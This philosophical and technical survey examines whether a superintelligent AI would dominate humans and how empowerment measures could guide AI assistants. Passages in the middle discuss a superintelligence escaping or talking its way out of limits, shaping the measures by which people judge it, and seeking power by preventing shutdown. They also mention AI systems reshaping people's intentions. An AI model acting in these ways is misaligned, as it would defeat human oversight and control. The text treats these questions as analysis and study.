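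Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", and one of Pettit's examples, retold by Simpson, shows why. You want to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make them promise to return it only 24 hours after you ask. When the friend refuses you a drink tonight, they interfere in your choice but don't dominate you, because they are acting on your terms. They would dominate you if they kept the key for the same length of time because *they* had decided that you should drink less.

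A master's conscience doesn't give the slave this kind of control. Pettit points out that someone who believes it is wrong to interfere may still interfere out of weakness or malice, so the check has to come from outside that person. He allows one exception, for an inner obstacle that disables a person as a phobia does. Lovett and Pettit also accept that no protection is total. You have enough if you can look the other person in the eye without their power to interfere giving you any reason to fear or defer to them.

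### Sparrow's argument

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that this would be a disaster even with the kindest of owners. His argument has three premises:

1. An agent dominates you if it has the power to interfere in your choices and you have no control over how it uses that power.
2. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in our choices, and we couldn't stop it.
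3. Its friendliness would not give us control over it.

It follows that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us. Sparrow thinks we should want to be free, so he concludes that we have strong reason not to build one.

His opponents mostly grant the second premise. They want to make AI friendly because they expect that nobody could restrain an unfriendly one. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which puts the AI's friendliness in the same category as the master's kindness.

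Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly AI might be different. It might interfere only when that was in our interests, but he replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might ask what we want and then do it, which he thinks is closer to freedom. But he argues that a government has to be "hostage to reason" in two senses: it must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and they must be able to overthrow it if it fails to. A superintelligence could meet the first condition, but we couldn't make it meet the second.

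Sparrow argues that even with a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us, we would still be at its mercy if it could harm us should it ever want to. We would be free only if the AI's design made it unable to want to act against our interests, which fits Pettit's exception for phobias. Sparrow doubts that we could build this into a superintelligence, or that an AI with such limits would be a genuine agent. He also warns that its fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own.

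Better institutions may not solve the problem. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence that tries to do its job and has a narrow mandate, which people have to renew at intervals and can override or end. He argues that people would still lack effective means to contest its decisions, because they have to understand a decision to tell whether it was arbitrary. Human institutions have several checks that work separately. If a central bank explains itself badly, for example, lawmakers can still question its governor and appoint another. Rost argues that with a superintelligence these checks would all weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge its work for themselves.

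The commenter on *Free to Optimize* who wanted fundamental choices objected to the AI writing the scheme within which people choose, whereas Sparrow objects to its power to revoke that scheme. If an AI wrote the rules and then lost all ability to change them, the commenter's complaint would still apply but Sparrow's would not. Only Sparrow's would apply if people wrote their own rules under an AI that could overrule them. Pettit's theory addresses both complaints because it gives citizens an equal share in controlling the laws they live under. Yudkowsky's proposal of stable rules doesn't include this.

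Sparrow also predicts that people would pander to the AI, as dogs and cats please us to get fed, and would struggle to plan while worrying about its reactions. Stable rules might prevent this if everyone were sure the AI would never bend them. But on Pettit's view these people would still be unfree, like a slave who has stopped worrying about his master.

### Whether being dominated would be bad

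Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow. He accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this would necessarily be bad. He first applies the argument to God. An all-powerful, perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could depose him. If Sparrow is right, we should hope that no such God exists. Anyone who would be glad if such a God existed must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, although others could accept the conclusion.

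Luck's second argument compares two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives people wonderful technology, luxury slowly corrupts them, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first future, the AI can't act against human wishes, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against their wishes, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us when that is right. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children can't have good care and intimacy unless their parents have some power to dominate them.

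The aliens are a good reason to want someone to have power over people about to commit an atrocity, but not over the daughter's choice between two firms, which threatens nobody. A superintelligence with the first power would also have the second, unless something outside it limited it to the first. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

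He does weaken Sparrow's doubt about built-in limits. You are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this means you aren't an agent. So an AI might be unable to want certain things and still be intelligent, though nobody knows how to make such an AI.

### Whether anyone has ever been free in this sense

Simpson argues that Pettit sets a standard nobody could meet. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can overpower him alone, though any two could together. If one is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to join in, the slave depends on both refusals, so those two dominate him. If all three are kind, two of them, rather than one, would have to change their minds to put him in danger, but his only protection is still what the masters happen to want.

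Simpson then describes a man from India's lowest castes drawing water from a village well. Within living memory, upper-caste villagers lynched people for this. In the example, every villager has since sincerely rejected the caste system, and the man fills his bucket without a thought of danger. By Pettit's standard, Simpson says, the man is still unfree, because the villagers' convictions are only an internal check. But all of us live among people who could overpower us if they joined forces.

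The state can't solve this problem. It would dominate its citizens unless they could rise up against it, and people who together can overthrow a government can also overpower one neighbour. Simpson concludes that if freedom is possible at all, it must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue.

Lovett and Pettit reply that not every collection of people who might act together has the abilities Simpson attributes to it. But they provisionally accept that citizens who have not yet organised can hold a government in check, so they need to identify a relevant difference between those citizens and neighbours who might form a mob. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks the republican demand for protection is too vague for us to tell whether anyone could meet it.

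Their reply wouldn't help us beside a superintelligence, which needs no accomplices. If Simpson is right, however, a kind disposition must sometimes be enough for freedom, which undermines Sparrow's argument. We would then have to ask how trustworthy the AI's character was. Even so, trusting one AI would be riskier in one respect than trusting a village, because neighbours who turn violent may meet resistance from those who don't, whereas a single change in the AI's aims could be enough to endanger us.

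### Possible and probable interference

Other critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how *probable* interference is. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but spends his days alone, foraging and meditating. He grants that the giant dominates the people nearby but denies that this makes them any less free.

We can split the probability into two parts:

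chance of interference = chance of wanting to interfere × chance of succeeding if it wants to

Suppose one parent has a 1% chance of ever wanting to block the daughter's career, and would certainly succeed. Another has a 50% chance of wanting to, but legal safeguards reduce the chance of success to 2%. The chance of interference is 1% in both cases, so someone who cares only about probability has no reason to prefer either parent. Lovett and Pettit deny that they ignore probability, but they want protection to make the chance of success as small as possible, however unlikely the parent is to want to interfere, so they would prefer the second parent.

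This preference would be hard to defend if we knew the numbers. But the daughter can ask a lawyer about the safeguards, while estimating the first factor requires knowing what her parent might come to want. With a superintelligence, the second factor is close to 1, so their product depends almost entirely on the first. Rost points out that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judged its record. Someone who cares only about probability may therefore still want outside checks, in case they have misjudged the AI.

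The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggests that the real wrong in the master's relation to the slave is inequality of status. If the slave knew for certain that his master would never interfere, he would have no reason to flatter her, but she would still be his superior. If inequality of status also troubles us about a friendly superintelligence, making its restraint more reliable won't remove it.

### Binding the stronger agent

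A stronger agent could try to free the weaker one by giving up its power to interfere. A promise isn't enough, because the stronger agent could break it. The daughter's parent could instead put money into a trust that has to support her in any career she picks. This works because a court, which is stronger than the parent, would enforce the terms.

Rome sometimes constrained a person who was temporarily stronger than anyone else. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. But a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited. He lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he hadn't. A superintelligence might face none of these pressures.

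Rost sees only a few ways a superintelligence could accept limits it was clever enough to escape. It might truly value accepting them, but then people would again be relying on its character. Its construction might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to do that at that level of ability. Or it might simply lack the ability to escape, in which case it would no longer be so much stronger in the respect that matters.

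The weaker agent would also have to be able to check that the limits were real, and somebody would have to decide who could lift them. If the stronger agent could lift them, they would not bind it. If nobody could, any mistake in the limits would be permanent, and the AI in Luck's second future couldn't stop the attack. Letting the weaker agent lift them is closest to the drinks cabinet, where you set the terms, but a much cleverer agent might talk the weaker one into releasing it.

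Several superintelligences with different aims might instead keep one another in check. Rost says this could change his conclusions about domination but doesn't analyse it. People would then depend on the superintelligences not joining forces, as Simpson's slave depends on his three masters.

### How much slack, and how secure

We work out how much slack the daughter has by imagining her choosing differently while her parent's intentions stay the same. To judge how secure that slack is, we also have to imagine the parent's intentions changing. Lovett and Pettit require protection against both kinds of variation.

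An agent can therefore have a lot of slack with little security, or the reverse. Suppose one parent leaves a daughter 6 bits of slack but could take it all back. Another parent leaves a daughter only 2 bits, under the control of trustees whom the parent can't overrule. The first daughter has more to decide, but if both parents tried to take the slack back, she would lose all of it and the second daughter would keep her 2 bits.

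Someone who cares about probability could combine the amount of slack and its security into one figure. If the first parent has a 10% chance each year of taking the slack back for good, the slack has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. The first daughter would then have an average of 2.1 bits after ten years, slightly more than the second. Pettit would object that this average leaves out the good reason the first daughter had to keep her parent happy during those ten years.

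## The view that the stronger agent should enlarge the weaker one's options

In the example of the 1,024 careers, the parent knows exactly how the daughter ranks them. A parent who has to guess could leave her worse off than if they had done nothing. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. The robot wrongly infers that the person wants door B and opens only that one. If it had opened both B and C, the person could still have gone through C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

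On this view, a stronger agent should expand the range of outcomes the weaker agent can bring about, without guessing which ones it wants. A parent who followed this advice would let the daughter choose her own career, and would pay for an education that kept architecture, medicine and carpentry all within her reach rather than call the friend at the admired firm.

A helper who correctly guesses a person's goal still has to decide how to help. Du and colleagues describe a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end or clear a path. Either would get the person there, but only clearing the path would let them walk. Yudkowsky wanted the stronger agent to improve the rules and then leave people room to act for themselves, whereas this proposal would have it keep adding to what people can do, which requires a way to measure what they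 can do.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced such a measure in 2005 and called it *empowerment*. They treated the world as a communication channel. The agent puts a message in by acting, and the message that comes out is the state of the world some steps later. Empowerment is the most information that could get through:

empowerment = the maximum of I(next n actions; state n steps later), over all ways of choosing the actions

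where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions would reduce your uncertainty about the later state. In the version that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set out, the later state is what the agent's own sensors register, so effects that it can never perceive don't count.

If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on a grid might be able to move one square north, south, east or west at each step, or stay put.

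| Where the agent starts | Squares it can reach in 2 steps | Empowerment | Squares it can reach in 10 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.7 bits | 221 | 7.8 bits |
| Long corridor, one square wide | 5 | 2.3 bits | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Locked room of four squares | 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits |

More time helps the agent a lot on the open floor but not at all in the locked room. A helper could raise the agent's empowerment by unlocking the door, without knowing where the agent wanted to go.

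Unreliable actions carry less information. An agent with two buttons that open two different doors has 1 bit of empowerment if the buttons always work. If each button opens the wrong door 10% of the time, it has 0.53 bits, and if each opens the wrong door half the time, it has none. The maximum in the definition usually comes from pressing buttons at random, but this random behaviour is only a way to score the agent's position. Nobody expects the agent to behave like that, and Salge and colleagues point out that even an agent trying to increase its own empowerment would choose its actions differently.

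If the parent leaves 16 careers open and the daughter can reliably pick any of them, her empowerment over her career is 4 bits, the same as her slack. But a parent who wanted to maximise her empowerment would try to put all 1,024 careers within her reach, which would give her 10 bits. Unlike optimisation power, which depends on how high an outcome comes in her ranking, empowerment doesn't involve a ranking.

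Empowerment also quantifies the discontented speaker's complaint about the helper who tops up your earnings to a million dollars. If the helper waits until the end of the year and you can't earn more than a million, your final sum is the same whatever you do, so you have no empowerment over it. A helper who pays in advance is harder to represent. In the model in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), the human and the robot act at the same moment, and the robot's action can depend on the state of the world but not on the human's choice. An advance payment would therefore count as fixed, as the contented speaker claims, and your empowerment would be high even if the helper would have paid you more for being idle.

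### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied when an AI would tend to seek power for itself, for example by preventing people from shutting it down. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A helper could use the same definition to judge how much power a person has.

They represent a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every state. To find the agent's power, you draw many goals at random, work out how well the agent could do at each of them from where it is, and take the average:

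POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

V(s, R) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, where each further step into the future multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

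Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, because it can choose the state with the higher reward, and the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average.

POWER can differ between two situations in which empowerment is the same. Suppose the daughter spends a year on one of two placements and then takes one of two permanent jobs. Under one arrangement, each placement leads to a different job. Under another, she can take either job after either placement. Both arrangements give her two possible states at any future time, so her empowerment is 1 bit however far ahead you look. But her POWER, with γ set to 1/2, is 0.62 under the first arrangement and 0.67 under the second. It is higher under the second because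 she can always combine the placement she prefers with the job she prefers, whereas under the first her preferred placement may lead to the other job.

Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to argue that empowerment can miss how present actions affect later choices, though they acknowledge that the measure could be adjusted. If you count whole histories rather than just final states, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, the daughter has 1 bit of empowerment under the first arrangement and 2 bits under the second.

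POWER has its own weakness, because it depends on the distribution the goals are drawn from. If the only goal in that distribution is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER.

### Why not just serve people's intentions?

Even a helper that could read the daughter's intentions perfectly might need these measures. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that AI systems that do what people intend can still harm them, because the systems' own best solutions increasingly influence what people choose. They argue that such systems can also reshape people's intentions. If so, the daughter could be satisfied at every stage and still end up with far fewer options. They conclude that designers should make preserving agency a separate goal.

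They support this with simulations of simple environments, in which an agent learns from experience how good each action is and bases its recommendations on that. An example constructed for this reference shows how advice could narrow someone's choices even when the adviser recommends only the better option. An adviser rates one career at 1 and another at 0.9. The daughter starts out equally likely to choose either, and each round of advice multiplies the odds in favour of the first career by 1/0.9. After 20 rounds, she has an 89% chance of choosing it, and the uncertainty about her choice has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.5.

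The narrowing follows from the assumption that the daughter gives in a little more each time. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how strongly real people respond to advice. The daughter also keeps her full 1 bit of empowerment, because she could still choose the second career. She would lose it only if that option disappeared, perhaps because the training course closed when everyone took the same advice. So a helper that monitored only what people *could* do might miss the early stages of the problem.

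*When artificial agents begin to outperform us* draws a similar lesson from a simulation of artificial agents that cooperate, defect, reciprocate or free-ride. A measure of how closely their behaviour converged stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 on average, and its author suggests that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better aligned with one another. But the model includes no humans, so it can't show whether they would lose agency.

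### Helpers trained to empower people

Du and colleagues tested the proposal by adding the person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. In their first experiment, a simulated person was trapped by blocks too heavy to move, and the assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. They compared this assistant with one that inferred the destination from a list of two candidates. Each entry gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the destination, and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

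| Where the person started | Inference, destination on the list | Inference, destination not on the list | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 100%, 4.4 steps | 92%, 4.5 steps | 100%, 5.2 steps |
| Centre | 100%, 2.6 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

The inferring assistant was faster when it had the right list. When it didn't, it sometimes put a block on top of the destination, and the person waited beside it forever. The empowering assistant always succeeded but took longer because it cleared paths the person didn't need.

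Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft, with help from a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that got a bonus for empowerment. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow, so they rewarded the copilot for being in states from which random actions led to widely varied positions. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowering one.

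The players also rated their control over the lander higher with the empowering copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Several said that it steadied the lander but reduced their sideways control. If the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

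In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) compare a good assistant to a parent who prepares a child to make important decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome. They replace the maximum in the definition of empowerment with what the person actually does. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states, added up over time with less weight on the distant future. This is easier to estimate because the assistant can learn from the behaviour it observes.

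They also proved a link between effective empowerment and getting what you want. For a sufficiently long horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β represents how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. A person with high effective empowerment must therefore do reasonably well on average. But the average is over goals spread evenly across every possible state of the world, and the proof also assumes that the person can eventually reach all of those states. Real people want a small and peculiar selection of what is possible, so the theorem offers them less reassurance than it seems to.

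When the block experiment used more blocks, the new assistant did much better than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than moving at random. Myers and colleagues then tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game, alongside a program trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the program scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one, 39 with one that inferred rewards and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. The new assistant also scored highest in two other kitchens, though in one it got only 8.4, compared with 6.0 for the random assistant. No real people took part in these experiments.

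Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They reasoned that a programmer who types something predictable has little effect on how the program turns out, so the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To produce training examples, they cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the text that followed was. They then trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a chosen threshold. The method doesn't need anyone to rate the suggestions.

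They first tested it on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative. They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who worked for 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit.

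| Result | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner, but it is less clear that they liked being empowered. An assistant trained for some other reason to make short, safe suggestions might have done as well. Ellis and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives trained to make short suggestions, but only with simulated programmers. The results for real people cover what they preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they had more influence over the finished program.

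The method also treats predictable actions as unimportant. Suppose the daughter has told everyone since she was nine that she will be an architect. When she fills in her university application, an assistant trained this way might well choose "architecture" for her, even though this may be the most important choice on the form. Effective empowerment has the same problem, because an action she is certain to take carries no information about the future, however much depends on it. She could still reject the suggestion, which protects her as long as she is paying attention.

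### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should maximise human power as their overall objective. Their measure counts the goals that a person could achieve, in a way that allows for human limitations. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is then

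power = log₂ (the sum over goals of probability^ζ)

where ζ is a number greater than 1. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. Raising the probabilities to a power rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, is worth nothing, because 4 × (1/2)² is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

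The AI doesn't know or guess which goal the person actually has, but it needs a model of how people make decisions, including their habits, mistakes and expectations of one another. In this model, people fear that the AI will respond to them in the worst way it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, though they don't claim it is realistic. People who know what the AI won't do can attempt more.

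This partly answers the complaint that slack is domination if someone can take it back. The daughter's power would rise if her parent credibly gave up the ability to block her offers, provided that fear of being blocked had affected her decisions. But the final score uses what the AI is likely to do, so if she was never afraid, the commitment would add nothing. The model also assumes that the AI can't break its commitments, which would be very hard to guarantee for a superintelligence.

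To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

score = −(the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power))^η

with ξ at least 1 and η greater than 1. This strongly favours equality. If ξ is 1, the sum in brackets is about 0.06 when two people have 5 bits each, and about 1 when one has 10 bits and the other has none. A smaller sum gives a better score. The AI adds up its scores over time, giving less weight to the distant future, so it has a reason to protect people's later power as well as their present power.

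Heitzig and Potham want the AI to show restraint in pursuing even this objective. It would choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best one, to reduce the damage if the measure turns out to be flawed. They cautiously conclude that this might be safer than telling an AI to maximise a utility function directly.

### Options that aren't worth having

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 1990 how easily a measure of freedom can turn into mere counting. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, they started with three principles for ranking sets of options:

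- all sets with only one option give you the same freedom;
- two different options give you more freedom than either of them alone;
- adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives you more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three of these reasonable-sounding principles is the one that ranks sets by their number of options. By the first principle, a set containing only "architect" ties with a set containing only "surgeon". By the third, they still tie if you add "carpenter" to both. Repeating this step shows that any two sets of the same size tie, and by the second principle, larger sets then rank above smaller ones.

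The economist Amartya Sen objected that you can't judge how much freedom a set of options gives without considering how good the options are. On his view, a daughter who can choose between three jobs she would hate is less free than one who can choose between three she would love. He rejected the first principle because being forced to do something you would have chosen anyway restricts you less than being forced to do something dreadful.

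Empowerment has the same problem because in a predictable world it also counts possibilities. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can help a person in one of two ways over three steps. It can make all four of the person's possible goals reachable, or it can block them all and connect a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person wants. The switches allow eight choices at each step, counting doing nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Making the goals reachable allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore connect the switches and block all four goals.

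You could reply by counting only the parts of the world that matter to the person. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that picks out what the agent seeks to control. If the parent measured only the daughter's influence over her career, the curtains would add nothing. Heitzig and Potham's measure would also score the useful help higher, provided that the list of goals didn't include every pattern of switches.

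But somebody has to choose the sensor or the list, which brings back some of the guessing the proposal was meant to avoid. This guess is at least easier. A parent can be fairly sure that the daughter cares more about her career than her curtains, without knowing which career she wants.

The two kinds of measure can disagree even without useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and compared empowerment with *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. The two measures picked the same best state only 58% of the time. A third score, based on how likely people were to achieve their goals, picked the same best state as goal revelation only 42% of the time. But the disagreements were usually small. On average, the best state for achieving goals ranked at the 96th percentile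 for goal revelation, and the best state for goal revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment. In environments like these, a helper who maximised one measure would usually do well on the next. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that the environments favoured agreement because every outcome was a possible goal, and that adding things nobody wants to control can entirely remove the agreement between empowerment and goal revelation.

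### Choices that close off other choices

People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday, and they don't want an assistant to obstruct the decision for that reason. The daughter can't spend seven years training as an architect and stay just as able to become a surgeon. A parent who always tried to maximise the daughter's options might keep discouraging her from specialising, much as the overeager copilot kept the lander in the air.

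A defender could say that the parent should increase the options available to her and never resist her when she gives some up. That is sensible, but it is an extra rule that doesn't follow from maximising empowerment. Du and colleagues avoided the hovering by giving empowerment a small weight alongside the reward for landing, which worked because everybody knew the aim was to land.

One could also look further ahead. Training as an architect closes some careers but lets someone design many buildings they couldn't have designed otherwise, so their options might eventually increase. Whether they do depends on how far ahead you look and how finely you distinguish between buildings. Looking further ahead also doesn't help with choices that leave a person with fewer options even in the long run, such as promising to look after an elderly relative, which may still be right to make.

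### Options that nobody can use

Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of actions would lead you to choose a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Under their definition of POWER you do have it, because the definition assumes that you always know the best thing to do.

They illustrate this with an agent that can go left or right. Going left leads to two final states, both easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of more than a trillion trillion. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can reach only one of the states on the right, so in practice its POWER there is 1/2 and it is better off going left. They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best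 plans the agent knows.

A person can also misjudge what their actions do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from *subjective* empowerment, the control it believes it has. If the parent secretly arranges for twenty firms to accept the daughter, her objective empowerment rises, but she may apply to only two because she expects the others to reject her.

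Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which someone swaps the controls for two goals, so that pursuing one produces the result meant for the other. Before the swap, the person achieves either goal 90% of the time. Afterwards, they act as before and never achieve the goal they are pursuing. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, because an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person was trying to do. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the number of distinguishable results is the same, so it doesn't measure whether the person knows which button to press.

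A helper can respond by explaining the options or making them simpler. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives it a reason to do so, since better understanding makes people more likely to achieve their goals. But the AI would judge people's understanding by its own model of them. If it underestimated the daughter, it might conclude that some options were beyond her and stop trying to make them available.

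### Empowering one person at another's expense

Most assistance experiments involve only one person, but influence over a shared world can be scarce. Myers and colleagues warn that anyone using their method has to decide whom to empower. They add that someone could reverse the sign of the objective to train an "assistant" that reduces a person's influence, such as a political opponent's.

Even a measure that favours equality can score a change as an improvement when it takes influence from someone. Suppose the daughter and a rival both want the one vacancy at the admired firm. Each has an even chance of getting it if they apply, and each could certainly get a job elsewhere. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives each of them log₂ (¼ + 1), or 0.32 bits. If the parent ensures that the firm will take the daughter whenever she wants the job, she has 1 bit and the rival has none.

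Total power has risen from 0.64 bits to 1 bit, because certainty counts for more than an even chance. The preference for equality doesn't always rule this out. With ξ = 1, the value that Heitzig and Potham suggest as an example, the sum in their formula falls from 1.6 to 1.5, so the parent's intervention improves the score. With ξ = 3, the sum rises from 1.02 to 1.13 and the score gets worse. Whether the AI should rig the appointment therefore depends on the value of ξ, which somebody has to choose and which can't be derived from the idea of enlarging people's options.

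### Influencing and being influenced

The measures in this section count an agent's effects on the world. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues (2025) define an agent's *plasticity* as the extent to which its observations can affect its actions. They use the same mathematics as for empowerment, but with the direction of influence reversed. They find that the two are in tension, so an agent can't always maximise both.

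At one extreme, everything the daughter observes results from her own actions, so she can't learn anything from the world that she didn't put into it. At the other, everything she does is a response to what she observes, so her actions only pass on influences from elsewhere.

A parent who made the world respond perfectly to the daughter's wishes would push her towards the first extreme. She could have any career she asked for, but she could no longer learn from rejections and job offers whether her drawings were good. She might have been relying on that information to decide which career to ask for.

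## What experiments and records show about control, effort and skill

Some disagreements about strong help depend partly on how people behave. If the daughter who wants to be an architect cared only about results, she should be happy to hand each decision to whoever would make it best. Experimenters can test whether people do hand over decisions this way, and whether reliable help stops people from trying, as Yudkowsky worries.

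### Paying to decide for yourself

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky mentions a claim that animals would rather reward themselves than have a caretaker reward them, other things being equal. He wasn't sure whether to believe it, because the principle cited for it seemed to be about something else. There is better evidence about people.

It is hard to test whether people value the right to decide for its own sake, because that right is usually useful. If the daughter wants to choose her own firm, she may just think that she would choose better than her parent. To show that she values the choice itself, a test has to measure what she would give up to keep it when she doesn't expect to choose any better.

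Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a laboratory method for separating the two kinds of value. They found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond any benefit they could get from using it. FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts has an entry for the paper, which lists one replication, by Buffat and colleagues in 2023, and counts it as a success.

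Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured how much people value control. Participants chose between betting on their own answer to a quiz question and betting on a partner's. Given their beliefs about who would be right, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had only wanted money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected winnings to keep control.

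An earlier version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler's *The Control Premium* (2012), describes the design in detail. The participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, looked at logic questions for 15 seconds each and estimated the chance that they or their partner would later answer correctly. They then chose ten times between betting on one of their own questions and betting on one of their partner's. Either bet paid $20 for a correct answer. For each choice, they could see their two estimates but not the questions.

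The experimenters also paid people for accurate estimates. Suppose you gave yourself a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. The computer would draw a probability at random, say 60%. Because your estimate was higher, you would win $20 if you answered correctly. If your estimate had been lower, you would have got a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of $20. Someone who claimed 70% when their real chance was 50% would therefore give up a 60% chance of $20 for a 50% chance.

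Owens and colleagues distinguished a wish for control from overconfidence. People with accurate beliefs and no interest in control would have bet on themselves half the time. The participants' overconfidence alone would have raised this to 56.3%. They actually bet on themselves in 59.9% of 813 choices, so only the remaining 3.6 percentage points reflect a preference for control.

That is less than half the published gap of 8.5 points. A separate group of 22 people saw the questions when they chose and never estimated probabilities. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, the same as the published figure. Owens and colleagues think people find it harder to choose the worse bet when their own estimates are in front of them. But nobody knows what those 22 people believed about their chances, so they may have been more confident than the others.

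The payment for accurate estimates could also hide some of the effect. People who would rather bet on themselves than on a lottery ticket will overstate their own chances to get that bet, so some of their wish for control will look like overconfidence. For both reasons, Owens and colleagues regard their 2012 figure as a lower bound.

### How much people would pay

Participants were less willing to keep control when it meant giving up more expected money. When their two estimates were within 10 percentage points, they bet on themselves 12 percentage points more often than money alone would explain. When the estimates differed by more than 20 points, nearly everyone took the better bet.

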